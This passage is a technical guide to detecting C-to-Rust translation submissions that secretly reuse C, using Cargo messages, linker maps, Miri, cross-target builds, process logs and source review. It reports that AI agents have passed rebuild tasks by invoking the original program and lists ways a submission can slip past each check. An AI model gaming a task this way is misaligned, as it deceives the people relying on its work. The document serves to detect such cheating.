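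Cargo also sends a `compiler-artifact` message for each compilation step. Its `fresh` field is true if Cargo reused an old result, which shouldn't happen in a clean build. Its `filenames` field gives the path of the compiled library, and `ar t` lists the library's contents. In the honest `libchecksum.rlib`, the object files have names ending in `.rcgu.o`, the suffix rustc gives its own. The wrapper's library also contains an object file with a name like `adler32.o`.

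Procedural macros can print to the same output as Cargo, so a line that looks like a Cargo message may come from a macro. A macro can add lines this way but can't remove Cargo's, so the verifier should reject a submission if any message is bad, even if a later one looks fine.

### The linker command and the linker map

Build messages don't cover C that enters through a link attribute or a configuration file. For that, the verifier needs records from the link itself:

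```sh
cargo rustc --bin checksum -- \
  --print link-args=/verifier/out/command.txt \
  -Clink-arg=-Wl,-Map=/verifier/out/map.txt \
  -Clink-arg=-Wl,--why-extract=/verifier/out/why.txt
```

The first file contains the full command rustc used to start the linker. If a configuration file added `adler32.o`, the command includes the path to that object file. But the commands for the honest package and the wrapper are almost identical. Both start with `cc` and name `libchecksum.rlib`, which in the wrapper's case already contains the C code that rustc packed into it. Rust's *Print Options* guarantees only that the output includes the linker's name and the text of each argument, so a verifier shouldn't depend on the exact format.

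The second file is the linker map, which lists the pieces of code in the program and the file that each came from. Without the addresses and hashes, the relevant lines for the honest package look roughly like this:

```text
libchecksum.rlib(checksum.rcgu.o)    checksum::adler32
```

For the wrapper, they look like this:

```text
libchecksum.rlib(checksum.rcgu.o)    checksum::checksum
libchecksum.rlib(adler32.o)          adler32
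```

The third file records why the linker took each object file out of an archive. For the wrapper, it shows that the linker took `adler32.o` because it defines the symbol `adler32`, which `checksum.rcgu.o` needed. This is better evidence than the map alone because it connects the C code to the Rust code that refers to it.

`--why-extract` is an LLD option. GNU ld puts the same information in its map file. According to Sourceware's GNU ld manual, the map also lists discarded code by default, so searching the whole file for `adler32.o` could flag a C function that isn't in the program.

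Assembly in the Rust source ends up in rustc's own object files, so the map lists it as part of the submission's Rust code. The map also identifies files only by name, which doesn't prove what compiled them. If a file looks unfamiliar, LLD's `--reproduce` option can help, because it packs every input file and the options needed to repeat the link into one archive, as *Analysis and introspection options in linkers* explains.

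### Comparing with a baseline build

Even a program written entirely in Rust contains some C, such as start-up files and support routines, and these appear in the linker map. On the musl targets, the map for such a program lists many object files from the C library.

The verifier therefore needs a baseline. It can build a small Rust program with the same compiler, target, settings and permitted packages, and save a checksum of every file that the linker read. When it inspects a submission, it ignores any file whose checksum matches. The remaining files should all be ones that rustc compiled from the submission's source.

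Comparing whole archives is better than comparing the individual object files inside them. A program that uses threads links different parts of the standard library than one that only prints text, so comparing object files would cause false alarms.

Each new compiler version needs a new baseline because the libraries that Rust links by default can change. An old linker command in the forum thread *Is there a way to get the default linker flags from rustc?* includes a library for jemalloc, a memory allocator written in C. Rust no longer adds jemalloc to programs by default, so its presence in a current build would need an explanation.

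### Symbols, dynamic libraries and debug information

Someone who receives a finished program without its build can still inspect the file, but the evidence is weaker.

The command `nm` lists a program's symbols. The wrapper has one called `adler32`, while the Rust implementation has only a longer, encoded name for its function. A plain name doesn't prove that the function was written in C, because a Rust library meant for C programs to load must also export `adler32` under that name.

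A missing symbol proves even less, because many developers remove symbols to make programs smaller. GNU ld's `--strip-all` option leaves out all symbol information. The compiler may also copy a short function into its caller, which can remove the function's own symbol, and someone can rename a C function before compiling it. A verifier that builds the submission itself should keep the symbols and rely on the map, which lists the source file even if the function has an unexpected name.

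`readelf -d` lists the dynamic libraries that a program loads when it starts. For the honest program on 64-bit x86 Linux, these are usually `libc.so.6` and `libgcc_s.so.1`. A submission that gets its checksum from the system's zlib adds `libz.so.1`. The wrapper with the build script adds no library, because its C code is linked into the program itself. The command `ldd` gives a similar list, but it may run code from the file, so it isn't safe for untrusted programs.

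The list also omits libraries that the program loads later. Searching for the functions that load them isn't a good solution, because harmless programs can contain these functions too. *Miri* (Jung, Kimock and colleagues, 2026), an article about Rust's interpreter, explains that the standard library uses them to find features that only some versions of an operating system have.

Debug information, which compilers write for debuggers, can show the source language directly. It has an entry for each compiled unit that gives the language and the compiler. If the build includes debug information, the wrapper has an entry for `adler32.c` that gives the language as C and, usually, the compiler as GCC. The honest program has a Rust entry instead. The verifier should check the language field rather than search for compiler names, because the compiler field written by rustc has traditionally begun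 with "clang LLVM".

A debug information entry for the C file is strong evidence that the program contains C. A missing entry is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because Cargo's release builds omit debug information by default and a submitter can compile an object file without it.

### Running the tests under Miri

Miri is an interpreter for Rust. It executes one of rustc's intermediate forms of the program step by step and doesn't turn it into machine code. Its main purpose is to find undefined behaviour in unsafe code. But since it doesn't link the program, C functions normally can't run. According to the format in Rust's *Miri*, the wrapper should stop with an error like this:

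```text
error: unsupported operation: can't call foreign function: adler32
```

Assembly fails for the same reason. If a program's `main` comes from C, Miri has no Rust code to start from. Jung and colleagues' list of supported operating-system features doesn't include starting processes, so a submission that runs the original program should fail too.

By default, Miri blocks access to files, so the honest `checksum` program also needs an option:

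```sh
MIRIFLAGS="-Zmiri-disable-isolation" \
  cargo +nightly miri run -- input.bin
```

Miri is available only with nightly Rust. Its default isolation isn't a security sandbox, so the verifier should still run it on an isolated machine.

Miri stops at the first unsupported operation, so the remaining tests in a submission don't run. The test tool cargo-nextest avoids this by starting Miri separately for each test. The verifier then gets a list of all the tests that reached C, which is useful if nine functions in a submission were translated into Rust and the tenth is linked from C.

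A submission can pass under Miri and still use C in three situations:

- **Miri has its own version of the function.** More than a third of Miri's source code replaces operations from outside Rust, including C functions such as `malloc` and `free`. Calls to these succeed.
- **Someone turned on native calls.** The experimental option `-Zmiri-native-lib` lets Miri call functions in a dynamic library. It works only on Unix-like systems, and only for functions in the files that the user names. It accepts only integers and pointers as arguments, which is enough for `adler32`. Jung (2025), in *What's "new" in Miri (and also, there's a Miri paper!)*, calls this feature "very experimental and incomplete" and notes that the native code runs without checks for undefined behaviour. The verifier should set `MIRIFLAGS` itself and keep out the submission's configuration files.
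- **The submission contains different code for Miri.** Cargo sets a condition called `miri` for code that Miri will interpret. Developers use it to skip tests that Miri can't run, but it can also select a different version of a function. The verifier should search the source for this condition, because otherwise Miri may be testing code that isn't in the finished program.

Before native calls had developed this far, running C and Rust together required a custom tool. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) built one by combining Miri with an interpreter for LLVM's intermediate language, and found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 libraries. That approach suits projects that intend to keep their C. Standard Miri is better for detecting wrappers because it stops at the native call.

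#### How slow is Miri?

Jung and colleagues timed a small program that fills a list with numbers and changes each one. Miri took about 3,000 times as long as unoptimised machine code on the shortest list and about 7,000 times on the longest. At a 5,000-fold slowdown, a test that normally takes a hundredth of a second would take 50 seconds, and a one-second test would take almost an hour and a half.

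The slowdown depends heavily on the program. *Asterinas* (2025), which describes an operating system written in Rust, reports that a version of Miri adapted for the system's kernel took only about 25 times as long as normal to run 134 unit tests.

Even the larger figure isn't a problem for Adler-32. An input of 257 bytes, each 255, makes both sums wrap around, so one short test covers the whole algorithm. For larger programs, the verifier can choose a few short tests that together reach every translated function. It shouldn't repeat thousands of random tests under Miri.

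#### False alarms under Miri

Many legitimate programs also use features that Miri doesn't support, such as network connections. Jung and colleagues ran the test suites of 59,136 Rust packages in Miri. About 52% passed completely, and about 22% failed because of an unsupported operation, often a call to a C library such as OpenSSL or SQLite. Another 6% timed out.

Translated command-line programs may do better, since many of them only read files and print text. Still, the verifier should read the error before rejecting a program. A failed call to `adler32` is strong evidence of a wrapper, but a network server needs `bind`, so a failed call to it is not strong evidence.

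Miri found undefined behaviour in about 8% of the packages. That matters for a translation whose purpose is memory safety, though it isn't evidence of a wrapper either. Miri is also useful for checking the thin crate that exports Rust functions to C, because that crate can't ban unsafe code. A Rust test can call the crate under Miri, although a C program can't.

### Building for a second processor or for WebAssembly

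Building for another processor can reveal precompiled C as well as assembly. An `adler32.o` built for x86-64 can't be linked into an ARM program, so the linker rejects it or reports that `adler32` is missing. A version written only in Rust needs no changes, because rustc generates new instructions from the same source.

C source, however, is as portable as Rust. If the machine has a C compiler for ARM, the `cc` crate will find it and the wrapper will build. The verifier should therefore install a linker and the system libraries for ARM but no working C compiler.

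A submission can also contain object files for both processors, or use Rust on ARM and C on x86-64. The second build doesn't reveal this in the first, so it is best to accept the program that passed on the unusual target, or at least to inspect the source for processor-dependent conditions. The verifier also has to run the tests on the ARM version, on an ARM machine or in an emulator, because a program that compiles may still not work.

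WebAssembly restricts the program further. Rust's `wasm32-wasip1` target produces programs that run inside a separate runtime, which gives them limited access to files and the clock. The program can't execute x86 instructions, load an ordinary Linux library or start another process, so a submission that passes its tests there does so without any of these.

A program with no native C code can also fail on this target, because memory addresses have 32 bits instead of 64, and threads and network connections are limited or missing. ARM causes fewer problems, but C's `char` type is usually signed on x86 Linux and unsigned on ARM Linux, so a translated library that assumes one might not compile on the other platform.

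### Programs that start other programs

A submission can avoid native code in its own build by running the original program:

```rust
use std::process::Command;

pub fn checksum(path: &str) -> String {
    let result = Command::new("/usr/bin/original-checksum")
        .arg(path)
        .output()
        .unwrap();
    String::from_utf8(result.stdout).unwrap()
}
```

This is safe Rust with no dependencies, and its linker map matches the baseline. Salle and colleagues found that AI agents rebuilding programs from scratch have done this. The remedy is to restrict what the program can do while the tests run.

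The first step is to keep the original program off the test machine and use its saved output instead. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable format, in which each test is a file containing the arguments, input, expected output and expected return code. For programs that change files, the test also includes an archive of the expected changes.

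Removing the original isn't enough, because other programs may do the same job. If Python is installed, a submission can use Python's zlib module to compute the Adler-32 checksum, and that module calls C. The safest test environment is a container in which the submission is the only program. Any folder the submission can write to should also forbid execution, so it can't unpack a second program there and run it.

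The verifier can also prevent the submission from starting other programs. On Linux, a system-call filter can block the calls that do this, although it has to allow the one that starts the submission itself. A limit on the number of processes is less suitable because a Rust program can replace itself with another program without creating a new process. Linux also usually counts threads towards the limit, so the limit could stop legitimate multithreaded programs.

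If blocking is too complicated, a log works almost as well:

```sh
strace -f -e trace=execve,execveat ./checksum input.bin
```

The log shows one successful start for the honest program, that of `checksum` itself, and two for the submission above. TRACTOR's test system already runs tests in containers under Falco, a security tool that Okhravi and colleagues use to track file changes. Falco can also report new processes, so a similar system could make this check with little extra work.

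A submission could also send its input to a program that is already running, on the same machine or another one, so the test environment needs to block network connections and contain no other services. Programs that use the network, or that exist to start other programs, need narrow exceptions, such as permission to contact one test server or start one harmless test program.

### C that runs inside an interpreter

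These restrictions don't stop a wrapper from storing `adler32.c`, compiled to WebAssembly, as a list of numbers and running it in an interpreter written in Rust. Such a submission starts no process, links no C and works on any processor. It also runs under Miri, because it is an ordinary Rust program that reads a list.

A reviewer has to read the source to find this. It requires both a block of data that holds the program and a loop that reads instructions from that data and carries them out. Neither is suspicious alone, since a CRC-32 checksum often uses a table of 256 numbers and a translated JavaScript interpreter needs such a loop. The reviewer has to work out what the data is for and whether the original program had anything like it. A genuine Adler-32 implementation has no table, so a large one would be hard to explain.

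Some clues can show the reviewer where to look. A standard WebAssembly file begins with a zero byte and the letters `asm`. A dependency on a WebAssembly interpreter is easy to see in the lock file. Interpreted code is usually much slower than compiled code, although a genuine translation can be slow for other reasons.

An AI model can do some of the reading. For their study of cheating, Salle and colleagues used simple text searches to collect possible evidence, such as compiled files, folders of copied source and calls that start other programs. They deliberately made some searches too broad. A model then read the evidence in context, with instructions to report cheating only if it could cite a specific file, command or quotation. A translation verifier could work the same way but would need different searches, because some of theirs looked for the original project's file names and copyright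 notice, which an honest translation may well keep.

Someone also has to read the code of libraries with a C interface. Okhravi and colleagues' tools count the operations that need unsafe code, but the researchers write that automation can't tell whether an unsafe exported function only converts its arguments or implements the logic itself. In at least one case, a team wrote a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that repeated all its logic without calling it. Both were Rust, so a search for C wouldn't have found the problem. The linker map can help, because linkers usually discard functions that nothing calls. If the safe function is missing from the map of an unoptimised build, the tested library probably doesn't use it.

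### Comparing the checks

| Check | Common false alarms | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo's build messages | Build scripts that only generate Rust | Link attributes and configuration files | Almost none |
| Linker command | The C compiler and system libraries | C packed inside a Rust library | Almost none |
| Linker map with a baseline | New support files after a compiler update | Assembly in Rust source, other processes | A baseline for each compiler version |
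| Symbol names | Rust functions exported to C | Renamed or removed symbols | Almost none |
| Dynamic library list | Permitted system libraries | C inside the program, libraries loaded later | Almost none |
| Debug information | C in the system's own files | C compiled without debug information | A build that keeps the information |
| Miri | Unsupported system features | Separate code for Miri, embedded interpreters | Very slow tests and nightly Rust |
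| Second processor | Code that assumes one processor | C source if a compiler is present, separate code for each processor | Another linker and an emulator or machine |
| WebAssembly | Threads, networks and 64-bit assumptions | Embedded interpreters, separate code for WebAssembly | A runtime and some changes to the tests |
| Process log or block | Shells and similar programs | Embedded interpreters, C inside the program | A container and some configuration |
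| Source review | Honest tables and interpreters | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | The most work for each submission |

The linker map and the process log are the best checks to run on every submission. They cover different routes, take little time and rarely flag a legitimate program once the baseline is right. An unexplained object file or second process is usually enough to reject a submission. Failures under Miri or on another processor have more innocent explanations, so a reviewer should look more closely at the source before deciding.
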